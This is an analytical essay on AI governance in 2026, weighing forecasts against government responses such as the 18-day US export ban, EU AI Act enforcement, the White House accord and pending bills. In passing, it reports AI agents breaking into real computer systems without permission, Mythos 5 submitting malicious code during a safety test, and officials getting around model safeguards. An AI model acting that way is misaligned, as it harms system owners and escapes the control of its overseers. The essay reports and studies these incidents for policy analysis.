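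If nothing terrible had happened by 2035, the panel might still praise a government that had only been lucky, as people do with near misses. Members might also vote with their party, as Americans seem to when pollsters ask about confidence in regulation. Forecasters would then be predicting the politics of 2035 more than the quality of the government's decisions. And the panel couldn't judge a failure that killed its members, so the worst outcomes would never count against the government.

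In the Metaculus question *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), forecasters estimate the probability that the policy response to such a disaster will be insufficient. The forecast was 75% in December 2024, based on 23 people, and later 78%. This is the most direct forecast of government failure on any of these platforms. But it covers only what governments do after more than a million people have died, so it leaves out any government that prevents the disaster. The question may also stay open until 2050, which gives forecasters little reason to forecast carefully.

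Surveys that set no criterion for judging a forecast get clearer answers, but those answers can never be tested. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts how AI and its governance would affect the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that almost all agreed governments were failing to keep pace with AI. An expert could believe that and still agree with LEAP that there is a 75% chance of a restriction by 2034, because a government can hold back one model and fall behind on everything else.

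### What a restriction would say about judgment

Even a clear-cut restriction on an AI release would be only modest evidence that a government handles AI well, because a government with poor judgment might also restrict a release if it panics, follows public opinion or wants to punish a company it dislikes. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that a government has good judgment about AI. Suppose also that a government with good judgment has an 80% chance of restricting a release by 2034, and one with poor judgment has a 60% chance. A restriction would then raise the estimated chance of good judgment from 40% to 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6), or about 47%.

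The absence of a restriction is just as hard to interpret. Officials may have missed the danger, or may have made rules strict enough that companies fix their models before anyone needs to block a release.

A restriction on AI could even come from a government that is becoming more authoritarian. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classes two, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert in the LEAP survey expected little change overall in that number by 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those eight include the United States, Britain and the three largest economies in the European Union, which are also the governments covered by LEAP's question about restrictions. Experts who expected more backsliding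 thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. An authoritarian government might cite safety to block a model that helps people evade censorship.

Forecasters could better assess a government's judgment by answering pairs of questions. They would first estimate how likely the government is to restrict a model within 30 days if independent testers find that it can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. They would then estimate how likely it is to restrict a model that the same testers find no more dangerous than those already on sale. A government with good judgment should score high on the first question and low on the second. One that overreacts would score high on both, and one that underreacts would score low on both. LEAP already asks for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress, so it could add such a pair fairly easily. It would be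 harder to find testers who have full access to the models and don't depend on either the companies or the government.

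## How governments have responded to AI warnings so far

Governments had at least three clear warnings about advanced AI in 2026, so people can now compare their forecasts with what officials did. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. In June, officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards on two newer Anthropic models. In July, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into real computer systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

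| Warning | Response | Delay | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of general warnings about catastrophic AI risk | California makes large developers publish safety plans, September 2025 | No clear starting point | Yes, with fines |
| Mythos, April 2026 | President Trump invites developers to share models before release, 2 June | About two months | No |
| Ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government bars foreign nationals from both models, 12 June | Three days after their release | Yes, until 30 June |
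| July 2026 incidents | EU asks developers for safety information, 24 August | About a month | Yes, with fines |
| July 2026 incidents | Six companies sign a White House accord, 29 September | About two months | No |
| July 2026 incidents | California sues OpenAI, 16 November | About four months | Not yet decided |
| All of these | Three major bills in Congress by 4 December | Varies | No, none is law |

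The California law came out of a long argument over who should regulate AI. Congress considered barring states from regulating it, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. State legislators then concentrated on transparency, partly because an earlier California bill that emphasized liability more had been so controversial (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law later that year, require large developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing risks.

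These laws are binding, but they leave developers to write most of their own safety rules. Both laws count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum. That danger sounded like science fiction to many people at the time.

### A voluntary order, then a ban

Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. Its officials began to sound very different after the Mythos announcement in April.

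Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Newsday reports. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that Trump had reportedly received calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders.

The order Trump signed on 2 June was weaker. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers can legally decline, and The Washington Times (2026) notes that the text rules out reading the order as a licensing requirement.

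Ten days later the same government acted much more forcefully, when the Commerce Department issued an export control directive suspending access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, on 9 June. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reports that the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company complied while disputing the reasons. Anthropic said it could only be sure of complying by switching both models off for all its customers.

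The directive's legal basis was export control, which governments mostly use to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. Under long-standing American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, which probably explains why the directive covered people in San Francisco as well as Shanghai. Using these powers to suspend access to a commercial AI model was new, and Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

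Officials cited national security when they blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. They had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). But a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, which had damaged the government's trust in the company (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government may therefore have been responding to both the models and the company's attitude.

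Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and that Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. The ban had lasted 18 days.

This episode is the best evidence so far that a government can act on AI within days. If officials did find the weaknesses themselves, it also counts against the view, common among national security practitioners, that the government can't evaluate models independently. It is less reassuring about whether governments will choose measures that fit the risk. As written, the ban applied only to foreigners, which was an odd remedy because an American criminal could have exploited a weak safeguard just as easily. It stopped Americans too, but only because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from its foreign customers.

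### Europe's new powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. For the first year the European Commission couldn't enforce them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains what changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now:

- demand documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model, and require access to it if necessary (Article 92);
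- order a company to fix problems (Article 93);
- impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the riskiest models got extra questions. More than thirty companies received requests and risk fines for misleading answers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

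It's unclear how much of this was a response to the July incidents. EU legislators had fixed the starting date in 2024, and the office also asked about copyright, which is unrelated to agents breaking into computers. The office would probably have written to developers that autumn anyway. The incidents may have affected the timing and clearly affected the tone. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". No recall appears to have followed.

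The Act also has a gap that affects the July incidents. It generally exempts testing that a company does before releasing a model, and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that found this left the Commission in an unclear position. The investigation also found that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit. That is little more than one person per company if the office wrote to more than thirty companies.

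Members of the European Parliament have complained too. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, said the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU about it under the Act, but both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post. Axel Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

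The EU has delayed some of its other AI rules. Those for stand-alone systems in high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission a contact point for enforcement. The EU has the strongest legal powers of any government covered here, but it has a small staff to use them and uneven help from member states.

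### After the July incidents in the United States

In Congress, the first visible results were requests and letters. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent audits, and a law that would leave states free to go further. They thought companies' voluntary promises would keep falling short without binding rules.

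Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Clearing committee is progress, since most bills never get that far, but it doesn't change what companies are required to do.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead of a law. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Axios reporter Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI, according to *Trump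 signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). That order should not be counted as a sign that the government takes AI risk seriously.

The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told companies to report incidents. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a review by an independent committee of its board.

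The dates make the promises easier to check, because an outsider can find out on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish, and the companies will write the standards themselves. Even if all six meet the timetable, they won't have standards until about six months after the July incidents.

"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on the companies, though. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Two weeks earlier, officials had shown in their dealings with Anthropic that they could act without asking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release. Because the requirement is informal, a company can't easily challenge it in court, and the public can't easily tell what it consists of. The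 next administration could also drop it without a vote.

The lawsuits came from states. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A court could order OpenAI to make changes, but lawsuits like this often take years.

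Eight other state attorneys general had sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main concern was children. These suits show that state officials are willing to take a leading AI company to court, but they aren't a response to the July incidents.

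### Three bills and a charge of "regulatory capture"

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models and had passed none. Hashim and colleagues compare the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
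|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organizations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can limit how fast models' abilities grow |

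The SAFE AI Act, the most far-reaching proposal, would hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply with them. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

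None of the three would override stronger state laws, a big change from the summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have blocked state laws for three years. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it blocked state laws. On 23 July, the two legislators introduced a slimmer version, the original FRONTIER Act. It would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Trahan has since dropped that part, but Obernolte isn't formally backing the new version.

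All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

AI companies have been among those asking for a law. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government evaluators inside AI companies. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. His reason was that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

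Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small firm that adapts models for business customers can't. The plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

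Sacks is right that fixed costs favor big companies, but legislators can exempt small ones. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, so Congress has to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for exempting small firms.

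The accusation of regulatory capture also fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits would burden a small rival more than Anthropic, but the 60-to-90-day wait would mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. And a company can profit from a good rule, so Congress can't decide whether to adopt one based on Amodei's motives alone.

### Britain, China and attempts at agreement

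In November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. His call does not bind anyone, including Britain. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

Britain's more distinctive contribution is its AI Security Institute's testing of models. One of the summer's incidents occurred during such a test, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In October, the institute published an account of what went wrong, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Government testing can evidently find problems that officials would otherwise hear about from companies, but it can also cause incidents.

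The test took place in July, after the US Commerce Department had cleared the same model. The institute had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the result doesn't prove the department made a mistake. But the two governments seem to have looked at different dangers. The Americans were worried about people getting past the safeguards, while the British test showed what the model might do by itself.

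China had binding AI rules before most other countries. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. These rules are mainly about what AI produces and who sees it. A nonbinding framework from a Chinese standards body, also from September 2025, does discuss loss of control. None of this was a response to the 2026 warnings, and far less is public about how Chinese officials reacted to those. The record is therefore mostly American and European, which is a serious limitation because China is one of the two leading AI powers.

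Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that 20 other countries have signed up and that the EU supports it, but that the United States opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. Any agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

### Quick, weak or sensibly patient?

Someone hopeful about governments can point to how quickly they have responded. Each of the three warnings in 2026 led at least one government to act within about two months, and the June warning did so within days. None of the warnings involved mass deaths, so officials didn't wait for a disaster, as most did with COVID-19. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that legislators Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill. This supports the old argument that visible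 signals would prompt leaders to take safety measures.

A pessimist can reply that very little of this was binding. The June ban was binding but lasted only 18 days, and the EU's binding requests have so far only required companies to answer questions. VandeHei and Allen summed up the American record in the 11 weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Several of the measures also had other aims, such as keeping technology from foreigners or protecting copyright, so counting every measure as a response to AI risk gives too high a total.

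A third view is that governments were reasonable to hold back. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president defended the White House's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials can revise a voluntary arrangement in weeks, while a bad law may last for decades. The June ban illustrates the harm of acting in a hurry, because every customer lost access to two models over a problem that the government considered settled less than three weeks later. Companies have sometimes slowed down voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks.

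Holding off on regulation is easiest to defend when officials are watching closely and have decided what would change their minds. The incident reporting and the promises with deadlines fit that description to some extent. Trump's comments fit it less well, since he has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as a "hoax". A president who believes that isn't weighing a serious risk against the benefits of waiting. But people who took the risk seriously might have chosen much the same policy for a while, so it's impossible to tell just from which laws passed whether officials were being patient or careless.

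### How much can three warnings test?

The record is so short that the conclusion depends on what counts as a response. Suppose an optimist thinks the US government has an 80% chance of responding to a serious AI warning within three months, and a pessimist thinks the chance is 40%. If any official step counts, the government responded to all three warnings in 2026, which is eight times as likely if the optimist is right than if the pessimist is (0.8³ ÷ 0.4³). If only binding measures count, it responded once, in June, which is 4.5 times as likely if the pessimist is right (0.4 × 0.6² ÷ (0.8 × 0.2²)).

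Even those modest ratios are too high, because the three cases aren't independent. They involved one administration, largely the same officials and two companies. A different president might have signed a stronger order in May or never issued the ban in June. What happened in 2026 is therefore better evidence about the Trump administration than about governments in general.

Some narrower expectations are easier to check. Few senior congressional staffers expected a federal AI framework to pass before January, and with a month to go, it looks unlikely to. The forecasts of when a government will first restrict an AI system's initial release are still unresolved.

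The record also leaves out warnings that never became public. If a company told officials about a dangerous test result and the officials did nothing, outsiders wouldn't know, and the case would be missing from the table. Governments therefore probably look more responsive in the table than they are.

Finally, all three warnings were fairly easy to act on. Officials could switch off two models for 18 days without much political damage, and the companies cooperated. Nobody has yet seen what a government would do if millions of people depended on a dangerous system, or if the company that built it refused to shut it down.
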